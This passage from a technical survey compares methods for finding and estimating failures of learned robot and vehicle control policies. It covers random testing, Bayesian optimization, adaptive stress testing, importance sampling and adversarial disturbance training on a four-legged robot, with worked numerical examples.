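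For a policy that fails often, the log is even more useful than the search. Xu and colleagues' humanoid log holds 12,000 episodes, and running that many random tests on the finished policy would reveal roughly 790 failures.

Fitting the surrogate also takes time. Training the ten humanoid models one after another takes about 200 minutes, and the search saved about 276 simulator calls compared with random testing, so the models save time only if an episode takes longer than about 43 seconds. The researchers also allowed 60 trials for tuning the model's settings. If each trial took another 20 minutes, the break-even point would rise to about five minutes per episode. Reusing the models in later searches of the same policy can lower the break-even point.

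Proposing configurations can take longer than either training or simulation. On the DonkeyCar driving task, hill climbing needed 30 to 40 hours to propose and run 50 roads because it kept producing invalid ones. Ranking random roads took less than half an hour. When Lin and colleagues ran the fuzzer MDPFuzz, its novelty calculation took about 553 seconds for a single humanoid episode that itself took about 0.3 seconds. Preparing the fuzzer's 2,000 starting configurations would have taken more than 12 days, so they switched off the novelty calculation.

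Gradients make each call slower, by a factor of about two in the condenser experiment and 1.1 to 4.7 in *RADIUM*.

Published simulation counts rarely appear to include the runs used for manual tuning. In the ARCH competition, ATheNA used a separate guide score for every requirement, each written by hand after reverse-engineering the model. For FlexiFal, which learns a decision tree from simulations, the size of the first batch was chosen by trial and error to be as small as possible while still finding violations. Khandait and colleagues acknowledge that such tuning can be very time-consuming.

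Parallel simulation can make random search faster than guided search. The terrain search for Cassie ran 4 million episodes in eight hours on two graphics cards, or about 139 per second. If the humanoid of Uesato and colleagues ran at that speed, 110,000 random episodes would take about 13 minutes. Their guided search took 76 minutes, including 70 minutes to train the predictor.

Random tests and Prior Random Testing parallelise even more easily than evolutionary search, because no test depends on an earlier result. A failure predictor can also select a batch of poses to test in parallel. In gradient descent and ordinary Bayesian optimization, each step depends on the previous result, although a tester can run several descents in parallel from different starting points.

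### The same problems for every tool

ARCH-COMP tests different kinds of search on the same problems, with at most 1,500 simulations in each of ten trials. Eight tools entered in 2026. Khandait and colleagues name no winner because no tool had a clear advantage over all the others and several ran only some of the problems. Most of the systems are conventional controllers or industrial models rather than learned policies.

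With fixed input formats, random testing found a violation in all ten trials for 15 of the 22 requirements that have a random baseline, and for nine of those 15 it needed fewer than 50 simulations on average. The table gives the number of successful trials out of ten for each of the other seven requirements, which are more informative. ForeSee combines CMA-ES with a search over the parts of the requirement, and ConBO-LS uses Bayesian optimization.

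| Requirement | Random | ForeSee | ConBO-LS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car stays below a speed of 120 for 20 seconds | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| Fuel mixture stays accurate after a sudden throttle change | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Fuel mixture stays accurate at high throttle | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Gap between the last two of five cars keeps returning to at least 8 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| All gaps between the five cars stay above 7.5 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
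| Magnet passes through a set sequence of positions | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Pacemaker gives 8 to 15 beats in ten seconds | 6 | 0 | 10 |

ConBO-LS beat random testing on six of the seven and tied on the other. ForeSee beat random testing on five but never succeeded on the other two, where random testing usually succeeded.

On the 15 easier requirements, Bayesian optimization had no clear advantage. ConBO-LS did better than random testing on eight and worse on seven. It starts every search with 100 sampled inputs before its model chooses any. On 11 of the 15, it averaged fewer than 100 simulations, so most of the violations it found for these came from the initial sample. It did worse than random testing on the other four, which concern the automatic gearbox. ConBO-LS looked for violations of ten gearbox requirements in one search, so the comparison is somewhat unfair.

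The throttle-change requirement is the best case for ConBO-LS, which found a violation after 102 simulations on average, almost as soon as its model began choosing the simulations. Random testing found no violations in ten trials. If each trial ran to the limit of 1,500 simulations, there were 15,000 simulations without a violation. Random testing would then need at least 5,000 simulations on average, with 95% confidence, or about 50 times as many as ConBO-LS.

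Some successes came before the search had any results to use. ForeSee violated the high-throttle requirement on its first simulation in all ten trials, so its starting point, rather than CMA-ES, must have produced the violations. GLLMPro, which asks a language model for inputs, broke the speed limit of 120 on its first simulation in all ten trials. Its prompts contain the names of the input signals, so the language model may have proposed full throttle and no brake. The gearbox model has also been public for about a decade, so the language model's training data may have included solutions.

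### Neural-network controllers in the competition

Two of the competition's systems have neural-network controllers. One keeps a levitating magnet near a changing reference position, and the fixed input format leaves only three numbers to search. The ranking of the methods depended on that format.

| Input format | Random | ForeSee | ConBO-LS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 277 | 127 | 76 |
| Free | 39 | 73 | 367 |

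These figures are mean simulation counts, and all three methods succeeded in every trial. When the input format is free, each team chooses how its tool builds the input signal, so the tools search different spaces.

A slightly more tolerant requirement made violations much harder to find. Near a reference position of 2, the standard version allows the magnet to be off by 0.065 and the tolerant version by 0.085. With fixed inputs, ConBO-LS went from ten successful trials to none, and ForeSee went from ten to five. ForeSee's successful trials took 809 simulations on average, up from 127.

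The second neural controller runs the steam condenser on which Yaghoubi and Fainekos tested gradient descent. None of the tools that attempted it in 2026 found a violation, but a year earlier one tool, FReaK, succeeded in all ten trials, with free inputs and an average of 45 simulations (Khandait, Lyu and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*, 2025). FReaK fits a simplified model, linear in transformed variables, to its simulations and searches that model for violations. Gradient descent with annealing took 62 simulations on the same requirement. A tester without access to gradients could therefore do about as well on this system, although the two methods may have used different input signals.

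The 2026 results also give reason for caution about using a guided search to certify safety. The Part-X algorithm divides the input range into regions, fits Gaussian processes to them and estimates what share of the range violates the requirement. One gearbox rule requires the car to stay in second gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. Random testing took 74 simulations on average to violate this rule, which implies that about 1.3% of inputs violate it. Part-X found violations in all ten trials, yet Khandait and colleagues list its 95% confidence interval for the failing share as zero at both ends.

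### Starting with the hardest cases

Prior Random Testing uses a guess about which starting states are hard instead of feedback from the simulator. Lin and colleagues assume that the hardest starting poses for a humanoid that has to keep its balance are at the edges of the allowed range. They assume that the mountain car, which needs momentum to climb, has the most difficulty when it starts at rest in the valley.

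The method places each new test as far as possible from earlier ones. If a tester varies the humanoid's lean between −20° and +20° and has already tried −12° and +2°, the next test is at or near +20°, which is 18° from the nearest earlier test. The lower edge is only 8° from a test, and the middle of the gap between the two tests is 7° from each. After that, the farthest point from any test is +11°, at a distance of 9°. The method tests edges early because they have a tested neighbour on only one side. If the hardest case lies in the middle of the range, the tester applies a formula that moves the edges there.

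When a test has several numbers to set, the method starts with the one that has the largest untested gap. It then keeps only the earlier tests close to the chosen value and repeats the process for the next number.

The four policies failed in 56 to 226 of 100,000 random tests, so failures were much rarer than in most of the other studies. The table gives the average number of tests to the first failure over 20 repeats. The third column is a check calculated from the failures in those 100,000 tests.

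| Task | Random, measured | Random, calculated | Prior Random Testing | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole (4 numbers) | 492 | 442 | 63 | 658 |
| Lunar lander (2) | 533 | 610 | 70 | 567 |
| Mountain car (2) | 2,177 | 1,786 | 444 | 96 |
| Humanoid (47) | 1,261 | 893 | 525 | 1,117 |

Lin and colleagues claim a saving of over 50% compared with random testing. The measured averages support this, with savings of 87%, 87%, 80% and 58%. On the humanoid, though, random testing seems to have been unlucky, and the saving is 41% when measured against the 893 tests calculated for random testing. In one passage the paper gives the minimum saving as 40% rather than 50%.

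The "best other method" differs by task. The four candidates were MDPFuzz, a curiosity-driven fuzzer called CureFuzz, a generator based on a diffusion model, and a version of MAP-Elites. None of them beat random testing on the cart-pole or the lunar lander. Every successful cart-pole episode earns the same reward, so reward can't guide the search towards failures. On the lander, some safe starts earn low rewards, which draws the search away from the failures. Lin and colleagues add that several of these methods are designed to find many failures, not to find the first one quickly.

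MDPFuzz did best on the mountain car, where low rewards surround the failures, but its 96 tests apparently exclude the 2,000 passing runs that the two fuzzers needed as preparation. Counting those runs, it did no better than random testing. On the cart-pole, 2,000 random runs would normally contain four or five failures, so a tester would have found one before the fuzzing began.

The comparison leaves out Bayesian optimization and failure predictors. It also leaves out an obvious control, random tests drawn only from near the edges, so the results don't show how much of the gain comes from the guess about difficulty and how much from spacing the tests evenly. On the humanoid, the advantage over CureFuzz and MAP-Elites was not statistically significant.

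Xu and colleagues compared learned predictors with fuzzing. In 50 simulator calls on the parking task, the two versions of MDPFuzz averaged 0.5 and 0.7 new failures, about the same as random testing, while the world model found up to 14.5. On the humanoid, no method without a learned predictor found more than 4. Fifty calls may be too few for a fuzzer to build a useful pool, so this result applies mainly to small budgets.

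### Choosing an approach

A tester who knows little about a policy can begin with 300 random tests. If the policy fails at least 1% of the time, these tests have at least a 95% chance of finding a failure. This advice rests only on arithmetic, but many of the learned policies in these studies do fail that often. Random tests also give an upper bound on the failure rate, which a guided search does not.

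If all 300 pass and the developer has kept the training log, a failure predictor is the most promising next step. On policies that rarely fail, it has reduced simulator calls far more than any other approach. The evidence at very low failure rates comes from a single study of five policies on each of two tasks. Later studies confirm that predictors work on other policies, but those policies fail far more often, and none of the studies described here repeats the test near 1 failure in 100,000.

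When there is no log, guessing the hardest configurations carries little risk, because a wrong guess wastes some tests but the even spacing still covers the rest of the range. Such guesses reduced simulator calls about fivefold to eightfold on the three small tasks and roughly twofold on the humanoid. The evidence comes from one study and isolated competition results such as the speed limit, so the size of the gain on a new robot is uncertain.

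Bayesian optimization suits problems where the simulator is slow, the margin to failure changes gradually, and there are at most a few dozen variables to search. The competition results support this for rare violations by conventional controllers. The evidence for learned policies is weaker, because most of those experiments counted the failures found in a fixed number of simulations on tasks where failures were common. If the margin jumps or barely changes near a failure, Bayesian optimization may do no better than random testing.

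An evolutionary search is practical with a fast parallel simulator and is useful for collecting many different failures. The terrain experiment had no random baseline, so running the same number of random tests first would help show whether a search is needed for a particular robot.

The evidence for using gradients is narrower than for the other approaches. Among the systems here, they clearly reduced the simulator calls needed to find a rare first violation only on the condenser, where FReaK did about as well without them. Descent with random restarts is worth trying on a smooth system whose equations the tester can already differentiate. None of the failure searches described here has tested it on walking robots, whose feet make and break contact.

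## Probability models of how likely the found failures are

A counterexample is most useful to a developer if the robot could encounter the same conditions in operation. Most of the searches described so far looked inside a box of allowed values and treated every configuration in it as equally relevant. With a probability model of operating conditions, the tester can rank failures by likelihood and estimate how often the policy will fail in use.

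### Four ways a failure can be unrealistic

| Problem | Example for the humanoid | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| A value lies outside the operating range | Almost no floor friction, for a robot that only works on dry floors | Measure the range in use |
| Each value is plausible, but the combination is not | High friction under the left foot and low friction under the right, on a uniform floor | Model how the values vary together |
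| The robot could never reach the state | Joint speeds that its motors can't produce | Compare with states recorded in operation |
| No controller could recover | A body that already leans at 60° | Run other controllers from the same state |

Implausible combinations are easy to miss because every number passes its own range check. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the friction under the two feet, measured in standard deviations from the average. If both follow normal distributions with correlation $r$, their joint density is proportional to

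$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{z_1^2 - 2r z_1 z_2 + z_2^2}{2(1-r^2)}\right).$$

Suppose the humanoid falls when the left friction value is 1.5 standard deviations above average and the right is 1.5 below. A tester who assumes the two values are independent ($r = 0$) would calculate that the probability density at this point is about a tenth of the density at average friction. With a correlation of 0.9, the fraction is about one six-billionth.

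The standing poses that Uesato and colleagues sampled were both reachable and recoverable, at least within the simulator.

A failure that no controller could prevent may still be likely. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the lane at the last moment. Such a crash counts towards the failure probability, but retraining the policy won't prevent it. Running a second controller under the same conditions can help identify these cases. If it succeeds, the failure was avoidable, but if it also fails, a better controller might still have succeeded.

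### Ranges around nominal values

In their Gym experiments, Ghosh and colleagues varied each parameter around its training value, reasoning that a simulator's parameters are only estimates of the true ones. They claimed that varying the parameters this way ensures the counterexamples can occur in the real system.

Such ranges can at most exclude values that are individually unrealistic, and only if the ranges are no wider than the real uncertainty. Ghosh and colleagues give no measurements to support the widths they chose. For the mountain car, the maximum engine power varies fivefold, from 0.0005 to 0.0025, which is a wide range for a known engine. They also had no physical car or arm to check the claim on.

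In their sensor experiment, the car overshoots most when all 100 readings place the obstacle too far away. If the errors were independent and equally likely in both directions, this would happen with probability $2^{-100}$, or about $8 \times 10^{-31}$. If the sensor had a constant calibration error, the same pattern would be ordinary. Both kinds of error fit the same range, so the range alone doesn't determine whether the failure is realistic.

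### Likelihood as a constraint, a penalty or a sampling target

Suppose the humanoid carries a payload and must stay within 0.5 m of its starting point. Floor friction and payload mass are independent and normally distributed. Friction has a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and payload mass has a mean of 5 kg and a standard deviation of 1 kg.

| Conditions | Friction | Payload | Margin | Density relative to average conditions |
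|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.80 | 5.0 kg | +0.15 m | 1 |
| Failure A | 0.45 | 5.0 kg | −0.20 m | 0.0022 |
| Failure B | 0.65 | 6.5 kg | −0.05 m | 0.105 |

Failure A is 3.5 standard deviations out in friction, while B is 1.5 out in both friction and payload. The ratio of their densities is

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{3.5^2 - (1.5^2 + 1.5^2)}{2}\right) = e^{3.875} \approx 48.$$

A search for the lowest margin would return A, although conditions like B are about 48 times as likely.

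One remedy is to search only configurations above a chosen density. Requiring the sum of the squared deviations to be at most 9 excludes A and keeps B. A box that allows three standard deviations in each number also excludes A, but it includes a corner where both numbers are three standard deviations out, which is about 18 times less likely than A.

Likelihood can instead enter as a penalty. The search then minimises

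$$\rho(x) - w \ln p(x),$$

where $\rho$ is the margin and $w$ is the weight on likelihood. The scores below leave out a constant that is the same for all three cases.

| Weight $w$ | A | B | Average conditions | Result with the lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.078 | −0.005 | 0.150 | A |
| 0.05 | 0.106 | 0.063 | 0.150 | B |
| 0.10 | 0.413 | 0.175 | 0.150 | Average conditions, no failure |

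The search returns an unlikely failure if it gives likelihood too little weight, and no failure if it gives likelihood too much. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, describe the same risk for searches based on reinforcement learning, where an agent rewarded for likely disturbances may learn to choose only those and never cause a failure. They used go-explore, an algorithm that returns to situations it has already reached and explores from there. In simulations of a car approaching a pedestrian, go-explore found failures in scenarios where other reinforcement-learning methods could not. It did so without a hand-made guide such as the distance between the car and the pedestrian.

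The third option is to sample failures in proportion to $p(x)$, so that failures near B come up about 48 times as often as failures in an equally small region near A. The gradient-based samplers described earlier do this approximately.

The probability of a kind of failure depends on the whole region where it occurs, not just the density at one point. If the humanoid fails whenever friction is at least 3.5 standard deviations below average, that happens 0.023% of the time. If it fails whenever friction is at least 1.5 standard deviations below average and the payload is at least 1.5 above, that happens 0.45% of the time. The second region is 19 times as likely as the first, although the density at its most likely point is 48 times as high.

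### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. Lee and colleagues state the goal as

$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}}\ \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t) \quad\text{such that } s_T \text{ is a failure},$$

where $x_t$ is the disturbance at step $t$, $s_t$ is the simulator's state and $T$ is the final step.

A reinforcement-learning agent chooses the disturbances. At each step before the last, its reward is $\log p(x_t \mid s_t)$, the log-probability of the disturbance $x_t$ given the state $s_t$. These rewards add up to the logarithm of the product of the probabilities, so a higher total means a more likely sequence. At the end of the episode, the agent receives a fixed bonus if there was a failure, or a penalty based on how far the episode was from failure if there wasn't. If the bonus and the penalty are large enough,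 any failure scores better than a safe episode. The reward doesn't depend on how severe the failure is, so once the agent has found a failure, it can improve its score only by finding a more likely one.

Suppose the humanoid falls if three successive pushes add up to three standard deviations. One push of three standard deviations and two of zero have a relative density of $e^{-4.5}$. Three pushes of one standard deviation have a relative density of $e^{-1.5}$, about 20 times as high, so the agent would learn to spread the force over all three steps.

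Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system that tells pilots to climb or descend. The prototype was compiled software whose internal state they could not see, so they controlled the simulation through the seeds of its random number generator. Each seed produces a disturbance drawn from $p$, and replaying the same seeds returns the simulation to an earlier point.

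Monte Carlo tree search chose the seeds by building a tree of choices from repeated simulations. At each point in the tree, the search either tries a new seed or reuses one that has scored well or has rarely been tried. With the settings used, a point visited 100 times has about 25 seeds, so the search returns to promising seeds instead of always drawing new ones.

The search ran 2,000 simulations from each of 100 starting situations with two aircraft. In 18 of the situations, it found a near mid-air collision, defined as the aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. For the other 82, the results do not show whether a near-collision was impossible or the search missed it. The 18% is therefore not a failure probability, and the starting situations also came from a distribution that favours encounters likely to lead to a near-collision.

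In one case, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot reacted to the first instruction. The climb then began from below the other aircraft, and the two nearly collided 36 seconds into the encounter. The sequence had a density of $5.3 \times 10^{-18}$, which Lee and colleagues use only as a relative measure. Such a low density doesn't mean that the event almost never happens. Any particular sequence of 36 coin flips, even an ordinary-looking one, has a probability of about $1.5 \times 10^{-11}$.

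The ranking covers only what the simulation treated as random, which was how the pilots flew when not following an instruction. The sensors had no noise and pilots always obeyed after a fixed delay, so the results could not include failures caused by a sensor error or a slow pilot, even likely ones.

Researchers later applied the method to cars. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning found likelier failures than tree search, and did so more efficiently. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) reports that in practice the method tends to find unavoidable failures and to repeat the same types. Corso, Du and colleagues added knowledge about driving to the search and found a wider range of failures.

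Lee and colleagues also describe a version that searches for failures of one system that a second system avoids. It runs both systems with the same seeds and rewards the agent when only the tested system fails. Every such failure was avoidable if both simulations received the same disturbances, but using the same seeds guarantees this only until the systems start to behave differently.

### Testing hard configurations more often

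Finding the most likely failure still leaves the failure probability unknown. Importance sampling estimates it by drawing configurations from a different distribution $q$, which contains more failures, and correcting for the difference:

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} W_i C_i, \qquad W_i = \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

Here $C_i$ is 1 if test $i$ fails and 0 otherwise. A configuration that is 50 times as likely under $q$ as under $p$ has a weight of 1/50. The estimate is correct on average as long as every configuration that might fail can be sampled from $q$.

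Uesato and colleagues show that the estimate varies least when

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\sqrt{f_*(x)},$$

where $f_*(x)$ is the probability of failure from $x$. If every configuration either always fails or always passes, this distribution contains only failures.

Suppose 99% of starting poses lead to a fall in one episode per million, and the other 1% in one episode per hundred. The overall failure probability is about 0.0001. The best sampling distribution $q$ draws half of its tests from the hard poses. Each fall then has a weight of about 0.02 if it came from a hard pose and about 2 if it came from an easy one. Sampling from this $q$ takes about 1/25 as many episodes as random testing to reach the same accuracy.

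The tester doesn't know $f_*$, so Uesato and colleagues substitute their failure predictor. They draw a pose from the operating distribution and run it with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted failure probability. Otherwise they draw another pose. To calculate the weights, they need the average of these square roots over the operating distribution, which they estimate from many more poses without running the simulator.

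The table shows how many episodes they needed for an estimate within a factor of three of the true value, with 95% confidence.

| Task | Random testing | Importance sampling | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34-fold |
| Driving | 11,000 | 750 | About 14-fold |

The figure of 510,000 episodes for random testing of the humanoid agrees with a simple calculation. At one fall in 110,000 episodes, 510,000 episodes contain 4.6 falls on average. The tester has about a 5% chance of seeing at most one fall, which would make the estimate too low by more than a factor of three. At 2.5 seconds per episode, 510,000 episodes take about 15 days and 15,000 take about 10 hours, excluding the time to score poses.

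The 34-fold reduction is much smaller than the 3,100-fold one for finding a first fall. A search needs to find only one weakness, while an accurate estimate requires sampling every important kind of failure. Uesato and colleagues argue that their results show good coverage. They checked the estimates against separate random tests of 20 million episodes for the humanoid and 5 million for driving.

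They also used the estimates to choose among 50 humanoid policies saved at different stages of training. During random testing, 36 of the 50 never failed, so the results could not be used to rank those 36. Importance sampling identified a policy more than three times as reliable as the one random testing identified.

### Failures that the predictor overlooks

Suppose another 1% of poses in the earlier example also cause a fall once in a hundred episodes, but the predictor rates them as easy. The true failure probability is then about 0.0002. In 1,000 tests, importance sampling runs only about five of the overlooked poses. In 95% of such experiments, none of them causes a fall, and the estimate is usually near 0.0001, half the true value. In the remaining 5%, a single fall with a weight of 2 makes the estimate about ten times too high. The estimate is still correct on average over many experiments.

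Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They expect their predictor to overestimate failure probabilities because it learned from weaker policies, and the humanoid version also gives unfamiliar poses a high rating. They suggest running random tests in parallel and using the random estimate if those tests find several failures. This requires at most twice as many episodes as random testing alone.

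A formal error bound helps only if it is tight enough. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with a guarantee for a finite number of samples, and discusses two standard inequalities that also apply to weighted samples. For a largest weight of $w_{\max}$, Hoeffding's inequality limits the error to

$$w_{\max}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

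with probability at least $1-\delta$. In the original example with two groups of poses, 15,000 tests give a 95% error bound of 0.022, which is useless for a failure probability of 0.0001. Bennett's inequality also uses the variance of the weighted results and gives about 0.00015. But the tester has to know the variance or an upper limit on it, and overlooked failures would make a variance measured from the tests too low.

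### Bayesian safety validation

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) uses a Gaussian process to map the failures. The tested system returns only pass or fail, so a logistic function converts the Gaussian process's output into a failure probability $\hat f(x)$ between 0 and 1.

In each round, the method runs three tests. One explores where the model is uncertain, by maximising

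$$\hat\sigma(x)\,p(x)^{1/(\alpha t)},$$

where $\hat\sigma$ is the model's uncertainty, $t$ is the round and $\alpha$ is a constant. Another refines the predicted boundary between passes and failures, where $\hat f(1-\hat f)$ is largest. The remaining test draws a configuration from the predicted failures in proportion to $p(x)$.

The exponent makes the first two tests depend less on likelihood as the search continues, so the search maps likely regions before unlikely ones. With $\alpha = 1$, the 48-fold preference for failure B over failure A falls to 1.5-fold in round 10 and 1.04-fold in round 100.

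For systems without randomness, Moss and colleagues calculate the failure probability from the finished model. They place a grid of 500 by 500 points over two input variables and add up the operating probability of every point that the model predicts will fail. This requires 250,000 model predictions, which take little compute, and no further simulator calls.

They first tried the method on three mathematical test problems with known failure probabilities. Each run used 999 evaluations, and the comparison methods fitted the same kind of model to points chosen in other ways.

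| Shape of the failure region | Error with their method | Smallest error with other points |
|---|---|---|
| One curved region | 0.7% | 26% |
| Two separate squares | 0.7% | 17% |
| Three rounded regions | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The other methods spread their points over the whole range, most of which was unlikely in the first two problems. Random sampling from the operating distribution found no failures in the curved region, even with a budget of 252,500 evaluations.

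With only 90 evaluations on the two squares, the full method had an average error of 3.6%, and exploration alone had 4.4%. A difference this small could be chance, because each average comes from five runs. But the full method found failures in 30% of tests, compared with 4% for exploration alone, and the most likely failure it found was about eight times as likely as the one exploration alone found.

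The practical example was a neural network that finds the runway in simulated camera images during a landing approach. It was a perception system, not a control policy, and each test used a single image instead of an episode. The search covered two parameters, the angle of descent (mean 3°, standard deviation 0.5°) and the distance to the runway. A test counted as a failure if the network missed the runway.

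The method found 571 failures in 999 tests, compared with about six expected from random testing. It estimated a failure probability of 0.0058, and the estimate settled after just over 400 tests. Random testing would need about 17,000 images to estimate this probability with a relative standard error of 10%.

Moss and colleagues did not know the true failure probability for the runway detector, so they could not measure the error in their estimate. Importance sampling is unbiased when the weights apply to real test results, but here they apply to the model's predictions. If the model misses a failure region, the estimate is too low, and a finer grid won't correct it. The grid is also practical only for a few inputs, since six would need $1.6 \times 10^{16}$ points. Moss and colleagues suggest other sampling methods for larger problems.

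### A different distribution for each state

Disturbances at every step add too many variables for a grid and also make ordinary importance sampling difficult. An episode's weight is a product over its steps, so small errors in $q$ can make the weights differ enormously between episodes. For example, if $q$ makes each chosen disturbance 10% more likely than $p$ does, the weight after 200 steps is about $5 \times 10^{-9}$.

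Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, train neural networks that take the current state and output a distribution over the next disturbance. For a pendulum that must stay upright, the learned disturbances push it further in whichever direction it already leans.

The method keeps a set of episodes and repeatedly proposes replacements drawn from the current networks. It accepts a replacement with probability

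$$\min\!\left(1, \frac{\tilde w_{\text{new}}}{\tilde w_{\text{old}}}\right).$$

The weight $\tilde w$ is the ratio $p/q$ multiplied by a smooth score that rises from 0 to 1 near the failure threshold. Near misses therefore get some weight, which helps the method move towards failures before it has found many. After each round, the method retrains the networks to make the disturbances in the current set more likely. The final estimate uses all the simulated episodes and the exact definition of failure.

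Delecki and colleagues ran ten trials of 50,000 episodes each on each of four systems. The last three columns give the average size of the error as a percentage of the reference failure probability.

| System | Disturbance numbers per step × steps | Failure probability | Random | Cross-entropy method | State-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1 × 20 | 1 in 51,000 | 81% | 53% | 6% |
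| Car approaching a pedestrian | 5 × 100 | 1 in 17,000 | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 1 × 40 | 1 in 45,000 | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 avoiding the ground | 6 × 200 | 1 in 15,000 | 74% | 113% | 9% |

An earlier method based on reinforcement learning had errors of 41% to 94%. Random testing would need an estimated 0.9 to 9 million episodes to match the new method's errors, 18 to 180 times as many as the new method needs. On the aircraft, the average error fell only from 26% to 18%, which does not fit the paper's conclusion that the new method's variance is at most half that of the other methods.

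The reference values came from 10 million random episodes, which contained only about 200 pendulum failures. This gives the reference a standard error of about 7%, so the experiment can't establish that the method's true error on the pendulum is as low as 6%.

The cross-entropy method gave consistent but wrong estimates of the pendulum's failure probability. The pendulum can fall left or right, but the method sampled falls in only one direction. Its estimates were about 54% too low on average but varied by only 5 percentage points between trials, so a tester who judged reliability by repeating the estimate would have trusted it.

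The pendulum and the car follow hand-written control rules, so these results provide little evidence about learned policies.

### When the assumed distribution is wrong

Every result in this section depends on $p(x)$. In the friction example, suppose the true standard deviation is 0.20 instead of 0.10. Failure A is then 1.75 standard deviations from the mean, and B is 1.13 times as likely as A instead of 48 times. If the humanoid falls whenever friction is below 0.45, its failure probability rises from about 1 in 4,300 to 1 in 25. Running more simulations would reduce sampling error but would not correct the error from using the wrong standard deviation.

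The choice of encounter model can greatly change the estimated probability of failure. Lee and colleagues list near-collision probabilities of 0.017%, 0.036% and 1.9% for one version of ACAS X on three sets of simulated encounters. The highest is more than 100 times the lowest. ACAS X did better than the system it was designed to replace on all three sets, by 17% to 54%, so in this case the comparison between systems was much less sensitive to the encounter model than the absolute probability was.

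A tester who has saved the configurations and results can correct $p$ later without new simulations, because changing $p$ changes only the weights. This works if the original tests covered the conditions that turn out to be common. If no test had friction below 0.5, for example, the tester cannot learn what happens there by reweighting.

The ACAS X study drew the starting situations for two aircraft from a statistical model fitted to radar recordings of the US national airspace. Moss and colleagues instead chose their landing distributions by hand, but say that learning them from flight data would give a more realistic failure probability.

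A recent example from driving combines field data with physical tests. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) works through a case in which a dangerous scenario is too rare in traffic to test there. Engineers learn the distribution of its conditions from fleet data, draw 1,000 sets of conditions from it and re-enact each on a test track. With $k$ failures in $n$ trials, and all failure probabilities considered equally likely beforehand, the estimate is

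$$\hat p = \frac{k+1}{n+2}.$$

With no failures in 1,000 trials, this gives a failure probability of about 0.1% per encounter with the scenario. The failure rate per hour also depends on how often a car meets the scenario.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses errors in the perceived position of the nearest vehicle as disturbances, without measuring real sensor errors. Those errors have skewed distributions that are expensive to measure and specific to the hardware, so the study treats $p$ as an upper bound on the perception system's errors. This is practical for finding weaknesses, but the likelihoods don't describe how often a particular car would fail.

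Assuming a wider distribution can lower the estimated failure probability, so it is not always more cautious. Suppose a car fails only when the position error is between 0.9 and 1.1 m in either direction. For normally distributed errors with mean zero, increasing the standard deviation from 1 m to 2 m lowers the failure probability from 9.7% to 7.0%, because more of the errors are larger than 1.1 m.

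None of the studies of walking robots described here fits the operating distribution to records from physical robots. Such records would help most in estimating how likely common conditions are. If friction follows the assumed normal distribution, a set of 1,000 floor measurements would have only about a one-in-five chance of including a value as low as that of failure A. Even with such records, the estimated probability of such a slippery floor would therefore depend mainly on the assumed shape of the distribution.

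## Tests on physical robots

A simulated robot may fall from a configuration that is common in operation but harmless to the physical robot. Checking this requires physical tests, and most of the searches described so far were run only in simulation. Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues, who also tested their terrains only in simulation, note that few studies generate failure cases for legged robots at all. The physical evidence comes mainly from one study of a four-legged robot, one set of track tests with a car, and a few smaller demonstrations.

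### An attacker trained to topple a walking robot

*Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) searched for failures of learned policies for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The main target was a policy that rarely fails in practice and had helped a team win the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics competition.

They did not fix the disturbances before each episode. Instead, they trained a second neural network, the attacker, to set them while the robot walks. It receives the same observations as the policy and outputs new disturbances every 0.02 seconds, within these limits:

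| What the attacker changes | Limit |
|---|---|
| Commanded forward and sideways speed | ±0.5 m/s |
| Commanded turning rate | ±0.5 rad/s |
| Error in the robot's estimate of its own roll, pitch and yaw | ±3° |
| Forces on the feet | ±15 N |

Each value can change by at most a tenth of its maximum per step, so going from one extreme to the other takes at least 0.4 seconds.

The attacker learns by reinforcement learning. Its reward at each step is

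$$r_t = -1 + 0.1\,g_z + 0.05\,(\omega_x^2 + \omega_y^2) + 5\sum_j \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{|\tau_j|}{\tau_{\lim,j}} - 1\right).$$

The −1 penalizes the attacker for every step the robot survives. The term $g_z$ is −1 when the robot stands upright and rises as it tips over, while $\omega_x$ and $\omega_y$ are the body's roll and pitch rates. The sum grows when the torque $\tau_j$ in a joint exceeds its limit. The attacker receives −1.1 per step when the robot stands still and −0.85 when it leans at 60° and rolls at 2 rad/s, so the reward provides some guidance before the attacker has caused a fall.

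Rewarding the attacker with the negative of the policy's own reward did not work. Bad walking reduced the policy's reward more than a fall did, so the attacker learned to make the robot walk badly rather than fall.

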